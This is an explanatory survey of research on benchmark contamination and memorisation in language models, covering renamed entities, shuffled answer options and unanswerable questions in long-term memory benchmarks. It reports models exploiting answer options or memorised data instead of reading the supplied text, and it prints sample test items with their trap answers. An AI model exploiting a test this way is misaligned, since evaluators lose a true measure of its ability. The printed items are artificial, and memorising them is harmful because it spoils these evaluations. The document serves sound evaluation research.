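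Older models were sensitive to odd names. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) changed only the name of the person, place or organisation in the passage that was the answer to a question. The table shows how often BERT, a small language model from 2018, found the exact answer on two sets of questions.

| Name of the answer | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
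|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| Taken from another question's answer | 78.7% | 59.0% |
| Real name from a public database | 78.8% | 50.4% |
| Random letters | 76.9% | 25.4% |

On TriviaQA, replacing names with random letters lowered scores twice as much as replacing them with other real names. On SQuAD, none of the replacements affected scores much. People wrote the SQuAD questions from the passages, whereas an automatic search matched the TriviaQA questions with texts that contain the answer but may not support it. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs learns to rely on prior knowledge about the names.

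Evidence from larger models supports this. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing "London" and other names with numbered labels severely disrupted a task that required combining several sources. The same labels improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because the original names had triggered false associations. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models notice mock politeness in dialogue, pseudonyms lowered the scores of four of the five models by 3.5 to 9.7 points.

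Some results from *MemoReason* suggest that unfamiliar names don't explain all of the lost accuracy. On questions that keep their answer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. OLMo 3 7B Instruct showed the opposite pattern, with a loss of 3.8 points from new names and no clear loss from new numbers. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo 3 7B Think.

Most models lost little accuracy on questions whose answers stayed the same, although they had to read the same invented names. This suggests that the names did not make the whole text hard to read. However, a model that recognises that Velanthor stands for France may also have answered these questions correctly from memory.

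The invented texts might also contain more mistakes. The rules can't cover every connection between the facts in a text, and the team corrected about 15 questions after a late audit found subtle problems. A few remaining errors in only the invented versions could explain part of a three-point gap, but hardly a loss of seven or eight points on the reasoning questions. Having people answer both versions would show whether the invented ones are also harder for human readers.

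Another possibility is that the text itself is familiar to the models, since the real versions are well-known Wikipedia passages that probably appeared many times in their training data. Replacing the entities makes both the facts and the wording less familiar, and either could affect the score. The team found no link between the size of the drop and how often the names in a text appeared in OLMo's training data (a correlation of −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). This is weak evidence against an effect of familiarity, because all 100 texts are about famous subjects and the measure is an average over many names.

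A third version of each text, with ordinary but unfamiliar names such as "Peter Marsh", would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the odd names probably caused the drop. GroupChat-Bench already uses ordinary names for its characters, so this problem should affect it less.

### When the system has to find the text first

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had used a paired design about a year earlier in *SynthWorlds*. They took 161,000 connected facts from the database Wikidata and had a language model write more than 6,000 pages from them, once with real names and once with invented ones. In the invented version, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. *MemoReason* describes itself as the first benchmark of its kind, but this is true only in the narrower sense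 that people checked and corrected all of its material, whereas the *SynthWorlds* pages were generated automatically.

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the knowledge advantage gap:

$$KA = P_R - P_S,$$

where $P_R$ is performance with real names and $P_S$ is performance with invented ones. They asked 1,200 questions that required facts from several pages. Without any pages, the six models had an F1 score of around 20 with real names and almost zero with invented ones, so the gap was about 20 points. This confirms that the invented names removed nearly all of the useful knowledge.

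A single search before each answer widened the performance gap between real and invented names by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. When the models received all the necessary pages along with some irrelevant ones, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

The main problem was therefore retrieval. The retriever, HippoRAG 2, found fewer of the right pages when the names were invented. It is also one of the memory systems tested on GroupChat-Bench, so invented names in a conversation history could hamper retrieval too. Reporting how often retrieval succeeds in each version would help show whether a lower score comes from retrieval or from the answering model.

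The SynthWorlds result with all the pages supplied seems to contradict MemoReason, where models lost accuracy even though they had the whole text. The names could explain this, since "Caleb Ardent" in SynthWorlds looks much more like an ordinary name than "Tarvien Molquesp" in MemoReason. The wording could also explain it, because a model wrote both versions of the SynthWorlds pages and neither is a famous passage. The questions and the models also differ. It is hard to say how much of MemoReason's gap comes from knowledge of the entities until somebody tests ordinary invented names on its texts.

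### Invented texts without a real twin

Earlier benchmarks mostly compared invented texts with a separate set of real ones. *MemoReason* argues that this comparison can't show that memory causes a gap in performance, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. A question about an invented person also has no counterpart about a real one, so researchers have no remembered answer to look for and can't calculate a shortcut rate.

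The results of Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, illustrate the first problem. They had a language model replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, translated the passages into Chinese and back, and generated new questions. They then compared the scores with those on three existing sets of questions about real Wikipedia articles. GPT-4's exact-match scores were:

| Questions | Entities | GPT-4 |
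|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | real | 69.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | real | 59.7% |
| MuSiQue | real | 57.3% |
| CofCA, two steps | altered | 53.1% |
| CofCA, three steps | altered | 44.5% |
| CofCA, four steps | altered | 42.3% |

Wu and colleagues interpret the lower scores on their own questions as a sign that models had memorised the real material. But the size of the drop depends heavily on which real set is used for comparison, because GPT-4's scores on the real sets differ by up to 12.6 points. Its score on their two-step questions is 16.8 points lower than on HotpotQA but only 4.2 points lower than on MuSiQue.

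A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a paired test. Wu and colleagues altered 300 HotpotQA passages in two stages, first replacing names and key phrases, then translating the text into Chinese and back. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the original passages, 65.6% after the first stage, and 63.5% after the second. The first stage lowered the score by 5.7 points, about a third of the gap in the main comparison. The second lowered it by another 2.1 points with the entities already replaced, so rewording a passage can lower a score by itself.

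For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid people to write nearly 18,000 documents about imaginary events and almost 90,000 questions about them, rather than rewriting existing material. All 18 models they tested scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, and Command R+ scored only half as high. Monteiro and colleagues take this as a hint that models rely on memory. However, different people wrote the two datasets in different ways for different purposes, so the gap combines the effect of memory with the effects of every other difference between them.

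The test without the documents is more informative. On TriviaQA, the models tested did about as well without the text as with it, and the GPT models did slightly better without it. A high TriviaQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read. This conclusion doesn't depend on a comparison with another dataset, because the questions are the same in both conditions.

Invented documents also stop being unfamiliar once models train on them. Monteiro and colleagues released theirs in five parts and scheduled the last for June 2025, so newer models may have trained on all of them. MemoReason can generate new variants from its templates, which makes it easier to test models on material they haven't trained on.

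### Invented news

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses invented news events. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, along with the people and organisations involved, 1,800 news articles and the questions. Real news with the names changed would still be recognisable, just as the plot of *Friends* is when Joey is renamed John. To avoid this, Glockner and colleagues had the model propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random.

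NeoQA has no matching version with real entities, so it can't measure how much familiarity helps. But because knowledge of real events doesn't help with its questions, other ways of getting the right answer are easier to see. In one timeline, Selvia Renek publishes an investigation under the hashtag #SourcingScandal and later questions whether a certification programme is robust enough. One question is what the person who wrote the #SourcingScandal piece questioned about the programme. To answer it, a model needs one article that identifies Renek as the writer and another that reports her doubts.

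Glockner and colleagues removed the articles with the first fact, which should have made the question impossible to answer. The models often gave the original answer anyway, and these answers made up 70% to 91% of their errors in such cases. The models probably matched the question with the remaining article without checking who the author was. In a test based on a sitcom, researchers could easily mistake such an answer for knowledge of the show.

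Even without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of these two-fact questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On questions about the number of days between two events, it scored 24.4%, no better than chance. Glockner and colleagues checked the questions it got right and found no obvious giveaways. They suspect that GPT-4 Turbo assigns higher probabilities to the true answers because a closely related model wrote them. A test with an invented history therefore still needs a no-history baseline, since a multiple-choice format may let a model pick the right option without access to the story.

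## Shuffling and rewriting the answer options

The options in a multiple-choice question give a model information even if it hasn't read the conversation history. They list the possible answers, and their wording or order may hint at the right one. Researchers can test for this by changing the options while keeping the history and question the same.

Shuffling the options tests whether a model has memorised a benchmark item or tends to favour one position. By itself, it doesn't show whether the model read the history. If "Ross" moves from (D) to (B), a model that read the scene and a model that recalls the show from training will both choose (B). Rewriting the options can reveal more, because a wrong option can contain the answer the model would give from training.

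### Scoring all 24 orders

Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, use the order of the options to detect memorised items without having the model answer the questions. Four options can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders. For each order, the researchers join the question and options into one text and calculate the log probability the model assigns to it. If the published order has the highest of the 24 values, they flag the item as leaked.

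If the model hasn't memorised the item and all orders are equally natural, the published order ranks first among the 24 possible orders about 4.2% of the time. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning to the order of the questions in a data set. Without contamination, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones.

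Only the excess over 4.2% is evidence of memorisation. If the published order always comes first for memorised items, and a share $m$ of the items is memorised, the flagged share is

$$f = m + \frac{1-m}{24}, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{24f-1}{23}.$$

*AnesSuite* (2025), a benchmark for anaesthesiology, applied the test to 500 of its questions, and the test flagged about 10% of them for most models. With four options per question, that would mean the models had memorised about 6% of the 500.

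Ni and colleagues checked the method by training two models on 500 benchmark items and testing them on those items and 500 others. The false alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Times trained on each item | Llama 2 7B, MMLU: leaked items caught | False alarms | Qwen2 7B, CMMLU: leaked items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 26% | 6% |
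| 3 | 93% | 18% | 82% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 15% | 100% | 5% |

The test often misses items that the model has trained on only once, so a low share of flagged items doesn't show that a benchmark is clean. False alarms are close to the expected 4.2% on CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, but three to four times as common on MMLU, its English counterpart. The higher rate on MMLU may be because Llama 2 had trained on some of the items before the experiment, or because the original order of the options wasn't arbitrary.

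### Options with a natural order

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes an MMLU question about an electronic circuit. Its options are "S=0, R=0", "S=0, R=1", "S=1, R=0" and "S=1, R=1", in binary counting order. A model that was never trained on the question could still give this order the highest probability, because similar sequences are common in ordinary text. The same is true of four years or prices in ascending order.

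Such options are common because test designers recommend them. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, cite advice to put options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, and report that more than 95% of MMLU follows it. Even a few such questions can distort the result. If 10% of a benchmark's questions list numbers in ascending order, and the model always gives that order the highest probability, the test will flag 10% + 90%/24, or nearly 14%, of the questions even if the model has memorised none of them.

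GroupChat-Bench also has questions of this type, such as how old Ross is or when his son Ben was born. Researchers could leave them out of the order test, but it would be better to put the options in random order before publishing the benchmark. Unless the model has memorised the item, its preferred order will then match the published one only one time in 24.

If someone reshuffled the options before they entered the training data, the published order is no longer the one to look for. Ni and colleagues suspect this happened with CMMLU, where the test flagged about 4% of items for nearly every model. Their second version of the test, meant for such cases, flags an item if any order has an unusually high probability compared with the rest. This version is much weaker. It was right about half the time after one round of training, which is no better than chance, and 80% to 85% of the time after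 ten rounds.

The clearest result comes from CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark. Its questions have five options and 120 possible orders, so the expected share of flagged questions is 0.8%. For Qwen2-72B, the test flagged 42%. A natural order of the options is unlikely to explain that, since the share for most other models was roughly a tenth as large.

### Asking for the missing option

The order test requires the probability of the whole input text, which companies often don't provide for their models. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, compared it with a generation method that needs only the model's output. They had the model write out the options and flagged an item if the model reproduced at least one of them closely enough. After training four models on 300 items ten times over, they scored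 both methods by F1, which combines the share of leaked items flagged with the share of flags that were correct. On MMLU, the order test scored 79 to 85 and the generation method 82 to 88. On a second benchmark, HellaSwag, the order test scored 78 to 96 and the generation method 96 to 100.

Reproducing a wrong option is particularly good evidence that a model has trained on the question, because it can't work out an invented wrong answer from knowledge of the subject. This would help separate knowledge of *Friends* from knowledge of the quiz in GroupChat-Bench, where fans made up the wrong options in the quiz questions. A model that could fill in a missing wrong option word for word has probably trained on the quiz, whereas it could have learned the right answer from an episode summary. The method would be less useful for the relationship questions, whose wrong options are mostly names and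 jobs from the show that a model could guess.

### Favouring a position

Early studies found that moving the right answer had a large effect on models' scores. When Zheng and colleagues put it in the same position for every MMLU question, Llama 30B scored 68.2% if that position was (A) and 41.2% if it was (D), while GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on the position. They attribute most of this variation to a preference for certain letters, because the effect shrank when they removed the letters and asked for the option's text.

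*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports differences of 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders. These are extreme values because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the most and least helpful order for each question. The researchers suggest that a model relies on position when it is uncertain which of two or three plausible options is correct. Consistent with this, the effect was larger on benchmarks where the models made more mistakes.

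Recent models' scores change much less when the right answer is moved. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the MMLU test with the right answer in each of the four positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
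| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.2 still showed position bias, with a difference of 20.8 points on the Chinese version of the questions, even when told to think step by step. Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in models that reason at length before they answer. The models in GroupChat-Bench also reason, two of them with up to 10,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues balanced the positions of the right answers. Position bias therefore probably has little effect on the average scores.

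Shuffling all the options is a poor test for position bias. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one point, and concluded that the position of the answer didn't matter much. But a model that always chose (B) would score about 25% both before and after a shuffle if the right answers were evenly spread across four positions. Moving every right answer to the same position would reveal this bias.

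Gupta and colleagues used a stricter score. They shuffled MMLU twice and counted how often each of ten models answered a question correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. Guessing alone would lower this score, because a guess has to be right twice, though Gupta and colleagues interpret the fall as a lack of robustness. A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest will score $k + (1-k)/4$ on one version and $k + (1-k)/16$ on both. For Llama, this predicts a fall from 80.3% to 75.4%, close to the measured 75.3%. The prediction is within four points for all ten models, so most of the fall could be due to guessing rather than to position bias or memorisation.

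### Answering from the options alone

A model can also choose the right answer from the options alone. To measure this, researchers show it the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four models on three benchmarks in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B chose the right ending to a HellaSwag story 58.5% of the time without seeing the beginning. People wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

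Balepur and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the items by giving them each question with four identical or four blank options. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none clearly did. The models' success without the question may have come partly from inferring it from the options. Llama sometimes guessed a question with the same meaning as the original and answered it correctly.

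In a test based on a famous show, a high options-only score is ambiguous. A list containing Paolo, Tommy and Ross is recognisably about Rachel's love life. A model that picks Ross may be using its knowledge of *Friends*, or a cue in the options that would also help a model with no knowledge of the show.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied the problem in a state exam for Ukrainian judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do without an adult. The right option, "minor everyday transactions", is a phrase from the law, while one of the wrong options, "various everyday transactions", is not. A model that knows the law can tell which is the legal phrase without seeing the question.

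To separate such knowledge from a habit of choosing certain positions, Ovcharov put the right answer in each position in turn. Suppose a model ignores what the options say and picks position $j$ at a rate $q_j$. Its accuracy with the right answer in position $j$ is then simply $q_j$, and its average over the four positions is

$$\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4},$$

however strong its preference. Anything above 25% must come from the content of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the right answer in the first position and 65% with it in the last, for an average of 36%. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and averaged 50%. Shuffling would have corrected Sonnet's habit, but it wouldn't have stopped either model from recognising the right answer.

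These scores are for 400 questions that had already passed a filter. Ovcharov had shown Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of nearly 12,000 questions in eight random orders and dropped those it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. A filter based on one model therefore offers little protection against a stronger one.

The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the newer models might have memorised them. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably trained on some of the exam. But when shown only the options, they did no better on those questions than on the rest, so their success seems to come mostly from knowing the law.

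### "None of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which became the right answer. A model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar phrase and has to reject all the other options. The researchers used MMLU, which is public, and previously unpublished Spanish university entrance questions. The table shows accuracy on the English versions.

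| Model | MMLU, original → altered | Private questions, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 92% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 60% → 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 85% → 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 87% → 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 9% | 72% → 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memorised content. However, the models had almost certainly never seen the private questions, so memorising them can't explain the 50% loss. Memorising the MMLU questions could explain at most the seven-point difference between the two losses, and the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

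In the paper's averages, accuracy fell more in translation than in each set's original language. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish translation, and the loss on the private set was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The paper nevertheless says that accuracy fell more in the original language, which would be a further sign of memorisation.

Much of the fall probably has a simpler cause than memorisation. Models may have learned to avoid "none of the others" because, as the researchers point out, it is usually a wrong answer in real exams. GPT-3.5 scored 9%, far below random guessing, which fits a learned aversion better than a lack of memorised answers. Ruling out every other option is also harder than recognising a correct one. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models in the table that were trained to reason at length, lost the least.

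The method tests whether a model can reject wrong answers, but it has a more basic limitation for dialogue agents, which is that it can't show whether the model learned the right answer from the conversation or from training. If the researchers removed "Maurice" from the options for the question about Joey's imaginary friend, a model that had read the scene and a model that remembered Maurice from training would both find their answer missing and choose "none of the others".

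### Wrong options that match remembered facts

A distractor, or wrong option, can help reveal the source of an answer if it is true in the training data but false in the conversation history. For most relationship questions in GroupChat-Bench, Kim and colleagues drew the distractors from other facts of the same kind, so a question about one character's job offers other characters' jobs as wrong options. For questions about partners, they prioritized the person's past and future partners. When Rachel is dating Ross, the wrong options might be Paolo, Tommy and Joshua, so an agent that recalls the wrong season gets the question wrong.

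These distractors also make the no-history baseline harder to interpret, because a model can know a fair amount about the show and still score low without the history. For example, a model may know from training that Rachel dated all four men but not when. It then has to guess among them and will be right a quarter of the time, the same as a model that has never heard of any of them.

Keeping the same options may fail to catch recall after a name swap. If the researchers exchange "Ross" and "Joey" everywhere, the options Ross, Paolo, Tommy and Joshua become Joey, Paolo, Tommy and Joshua. The correct answer is now "Joey". A model that remembers the show would otherwise answer "Ross", but that is no longer an option, so it has to use the history, guess, or say that it doesn't know. None of these responses reveals that it first recalled Ross.

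The test can detect recall only when the remembered answer is among the options. If a model would answer from training on 10% of the altered questions, and the options include the remembered answer for 40% of those, recall will be visible in 4% of the answers. To catch the rest, researchers would have to include the remembered answer in the options for every altered question. If they renamed Joey's imaginary friend from "Maurice" to "Walter", for example, the options would need to include both names.

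Adding the remembered answer to the options creates two smaller problems. Seeing "Maurice" on the list may remind a model of a fact it wouldn't have recalled by itself, so the test could exaggerate how often the agent relies on training in normal use. Also, balancing the positions of the right answers doesn't balance those of the remembered ones. If the remembered answer were usually option (A), a model that tends to choose (A) would seem to be recalling the show.

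### Removing the options

An open-ended question lets the model give any answer, including a remembered one that the test designers didn't think of. Kim and colleagues gave the characters new names and tested their own memory system, GroupChat-Mem, with three question formats. They listed the options by letter, wrote them into the question ("Was it Emily, Monica, Ryan, Rachel, or do you not know?"), or left them out.

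| Show | Model | Lettered options | Options in the question | No options | Fall from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | Qwen3.5 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 13.4 |
| *Friends* | Gemma 4 | 77.6 | 73.7 | 59.0 | 18.6 |
| *Friends* | GPT-OSS | 64.8 | 63.4 | 45.0 | 19.8 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | Qwen3.5 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 58.3 | 19.3 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 23.7 |
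| *The Big Bang Theory* | GPT-OSS | 70.3 | 68.8 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| *The Office* | Qwen3.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 25.8 |
| *The Office* | Gemma 4 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 49.5 | 27.6 |
| *The Office* | GPT-OSS | 69.0 | 68.8 | 43.2 | 25.8 |

Removing the letters made little difference, but removing the options lowered the scores by 13 to 29 points. With the usual correction for guessing among five options, lucky guesses contribute 5 to 9 points to the scores in the first column, which leaves 8 to 22 points of the drop unexplained.

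Part of the remainder comes from the task itself, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. A model that half understands a scene can often tell which of five options fits. *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of mathematics problems, provides some support for this. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions without options, even when it got credit only for those it answered correctly with the options in five different orders, which would rule out most lucky guesses.

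Kim and colleagues also scored the free answers differently, by word overlap with the options or by exact match. One reference answer is "Monica went back for her jacket", and an agent that says "she'd forgotten her coat" would get little or no credit. Long answers like this are more common in the fan-quiz questions than in the relationship questions, where a single name is usually enough.

None of these explanations depends on whether the agent used the history or its training data. Removing the options makes the questions harder both for an agent that read the right scene and for one that vaguely remembers the episode from training. The drop in scores shows that the multiple-choice scores overstate what the agents can produce without options, but it doesn't show that the difference came from training data. Asking the open-ended questions without the history would test that more directly.

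*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) recommends having the model reason about the question before it sees the options, and then choose one. This keeps the simple scoring of multiple choice and limits how much the options can shape the reasoning. The paper also warns that harder distractors don't reliably stop models from exploiting the options. In a dialogue test, the reasoning the model produces before seeing the options could also reveal a remembered answer that isn't among them, such as "Ross" after the name swap.

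## Asking what the history cannot answer

Researchers can also ask a dialogue agent about something its conversation history doesn't contain. The right reply is "I don't know". If the agent gives a true answer instead, it must have learned that answer in training or guessed it.

This control needs no new names or planted facts, so the script can stay as it is. But it detects knowledge from training only when the agent uses it, and a model that has learned about the show may still decline to answer. The control also needs facts that a model could have learned in training, which GroupChat-Bench has. The people in LoCoMo and LongMemEval are invented, so wrong answers to the unanswerable questions in those benchmarks usually have a cause other than training data.

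### What Ross doesn't know

In GroupChat-Bench, a fan-quiz question is unanswerable if the agent's character (Ross, Sheldon or Michael, depending on the show) missed every scene with the evidence. Kim and colleagues treat a relationship question as unanswerable if the history contains no evidence when it is asked, so the same question can have a different right answer a season later.

In *Friends*, Monica and Chandler hide their relationship, and Rachel and Phoebe find out before Ross does. Until a scene with Ross reveals the secret, the agent playing Ross should answer "I don't know" when asked who Monica's boyfriend is. A model that has learned the plot from its training data may well answer "Chandler", which would be marked wrong.

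The options in the fan-quiz questions make it possible to estimate how often this happens. Besides "I don't know", each question has one option that is true in the show and three that are false. Say an agent answers 100 unanswerable quiz questions. It declines 70, picks the true option 18 times and picks a false one 12 times. If the false picks are guesses, each false option attracted about four of them, and the true option should have attracted about four as well. The other 14 true picks probably come from knowledge of the show. With $T$ true picks and $F$ false ones, the estimate is

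$$T - \frac{F}{3}.$$

This estimate will be too high if the true option is also the most plausible of the four. Kim and colleagues report separate scores for fan-quiz and relationship questions but not for unanswerable ones, so nobody can make the estimate from their published scores.

Kim and colleagues set the share of unanswerable questions in the test at 20% to balance the answer key. The share is lower among all the questions the simulator could draw, at 11% for *Friends*, 5% for *The Big Bang Theory* and 17% for *The Office*.

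The rule depends on whether Ross is in a scene, which isn't quite the same as what he knows. The agent reads every line of his scenes, including any that other characters whisper out of his hearing. The rule can also miss things Ross does know, because the researchers looked for a quiz question's evidence only in its own episode. If a friend tells Ross about the event in a later episode and the question comes up after that, the agent could give the true answer from its history and be marked wrong. A tester would have to search the later scenes for such retellings before treating true answers as proof of outside knowledge.

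Some memory systems also make it harder for the model to stick to "I don't know". When the model gives that reply, GroupChat-Mem looks up facts about one more person or thing at a time, prompts the model again after each step, and accepts the first reply that isn't "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, each step is another chance for the model to give an unfounded answer. A model that does so 5% of the time would do so at least once in four independent attempts about 19% of the time. The extra search raised GroupChat-Mem's overall accuracy by 1.5 points, but its accuracy on unanswerable questions could still have fallen.

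### Questions about invented people

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations that people and language models produced together. One of its five question categories is called "adversarial". The original release had 50 conversations, and some papers still give its total of 7,512 questions. Most researchers now use a file of ten conversations. The first author, posting on GitHub as adymaharana, explained that the team kept only the longest ones. The ten-conversation file has 1,986 questions, including 446 adversarial ones.

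The Chinese-language guide *LoCoMo 数据集说明* (2026) prints one of these questions: "What did Caroline realize after her charity race?" Melanie ran the race and realised that self-care is important, so the right reply is that the conversation contains no such information about Caroline.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the unanswerable questions in *LongMemEval* by rewriting 30 of its 500 questions to rest on a false premise. In one, a user who has talked about a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank asks how many fish are in the 30-gallon tank. The expected reply is that the user never mentioned such a tank.

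An unanswerable question in LongMemEval can differ only slightly from an answerable one. One answerable question is how many Korean restaurants the user has tried in their city, and the answer is four. The unanswerable version is about Italian restaurants. The memory system Hindsight got both right, according to replies its developers published.

Hindsight failed on a question about how many engineers the user led after becoming "Software Engineer Manager". The history mentions only a new role as Senior Software Engineer, with a team of five. Hindsight replied that the user leads five engineers "in your new role as Senior Software Engineer". This reply used the number from the history and corrected the job title, but it counted as wrong because it didn't point out the false premise.

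| Benchmark | Why the history has no answer | Unanswerable questions | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupChat-Bench, *Friends* | Ross missed the scene, or it comes later | 474 of 2,364 (20%) | A true fact about the show |
| LoCoMo | The question is misleading, for example because it names the wrong speaker | 446 of 1,986 (22%) | A fact about the other speaker |
| LongMemEval | The user never mentioned the thing in question | 30 of 500 (6%) | A fact about something similar |

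A model can't have learned from its training data how many engineers an invented user leads, unless it trained on the benchmark itself. The history does contain a tempting wrong answer, but it describes another person or thing. A system that gives that answer has probably overlooked a detail or mixed up two people.

The effect of retrieval on these questions fits that explanation. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested 209 of LoCoMo's adversarial questions. When the agent received the three conversation turns most similar to the question, it correctly abstained on 63.6% of the questions. When a language model reordered the search results by relevance and the agent received the top three, the rate fell to 48.8%. Text that looks more relevant seems to make a model less likely to say that something never came up. It is not obvious why the rate would fall if the wrong answers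 came from training data.

The effect depends on how much text the agent receives. With 20 turns instead of three, the agent abstained on 47.8% of the questions without the reordering and 53.1% with it. The paper also reports that another reordering method lowered abstention on LongMemEval from 70.0% to 63.3%, but this is a difference of only two questions out of 30. A score of 70% on 30 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 83%.

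*Route to Remember* (2026) compared several ways of storing LoCoMo's conversations, including as extracted text and in extra model weights trained on the sessions. All of these methods did badly on the adversarial questions. Adding a step in which the system checked its answer and generated a new one if necessary raised the score on those questions to 73.1%. The best overall score rose from 46.9% to 60.4%, so any loss on the answerable questions was smaller than the gain.

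### Does the adversarial category lack correct answers?

*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) leaves out LoCoMo's adversarial questions because they have no ground-truth answers, which is nearly true of the data file. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, counted 444 adversarial questions with an empty answer, and the other two are yes-or-no questions.

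But the data set does imply that the correct reply to all 444 questions is that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. The file also records the wrong answer each question is meant to provoke, in a field named `adversarial_answer`. For the question about Caroline's race, that field contains "self-care is important".

The name of this field has misled people. The Chinese guide says the field contains the answer that can be inferred from the conversation, and the software it documents loads that content as the correct answer. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) made the same mistake in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*. They write that the adversarial questions "are not unanswerable questions" and quote "self-care is important" as a reference answer.

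Their paper compares a memory system that stores short facts with one that searches the original text. The percentages below are their published scores.

| Questions | Stored facts | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary categories | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Adversarial | 35.9 | 50.4 |
| All five | 63.4 | 61.4 |

Edogun and colleagues conclude that storing facts loses the wording of a conversation, and that the adversarial questions happen to reward exact wording. More likely, the system with the original text was misled by these questions more often. Each stored fact names the person it is about, which may make it easier for the system to notice that Melanie ran the race.

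The scores can't be inverted exactly, because a reply that avoids the trap may still be wrong in another way. If all such replies were proper refusals, the stored facts would score about 64% on the adversarial questions and the original text about 50%. The stored facts would then lead by between eight and nine points across all five categories, instead of two.

Tanguturi found a different error in a LoCoMo test script from the Mem0 code. If the correct answer is empty, the script marks every reply as wrong, so a system that refuses gets the same zero as one that makes something up. No system can earn points on these questions, which make up 22% of the benchmark. A published score on the adversarial category could therefore be the rate of refusals, the rate of falling for the trap, or an automatic zero. Readers have to check the scoring code or the prompt to know which.

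### Credit for an empty memory

LoCoMo's own scoring rule avoids these errors but can penalize helpful replies. According to *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025), a reply to an adversarial question scores 1 if it contains the words "no information available" and 0 otherwise. "Melanie ran that race, not Caroline" would score 0, although it is arguably the most helpful reply. LongMemEval uses a language model as the judge, which can accept a refusal in any wording. Wu and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

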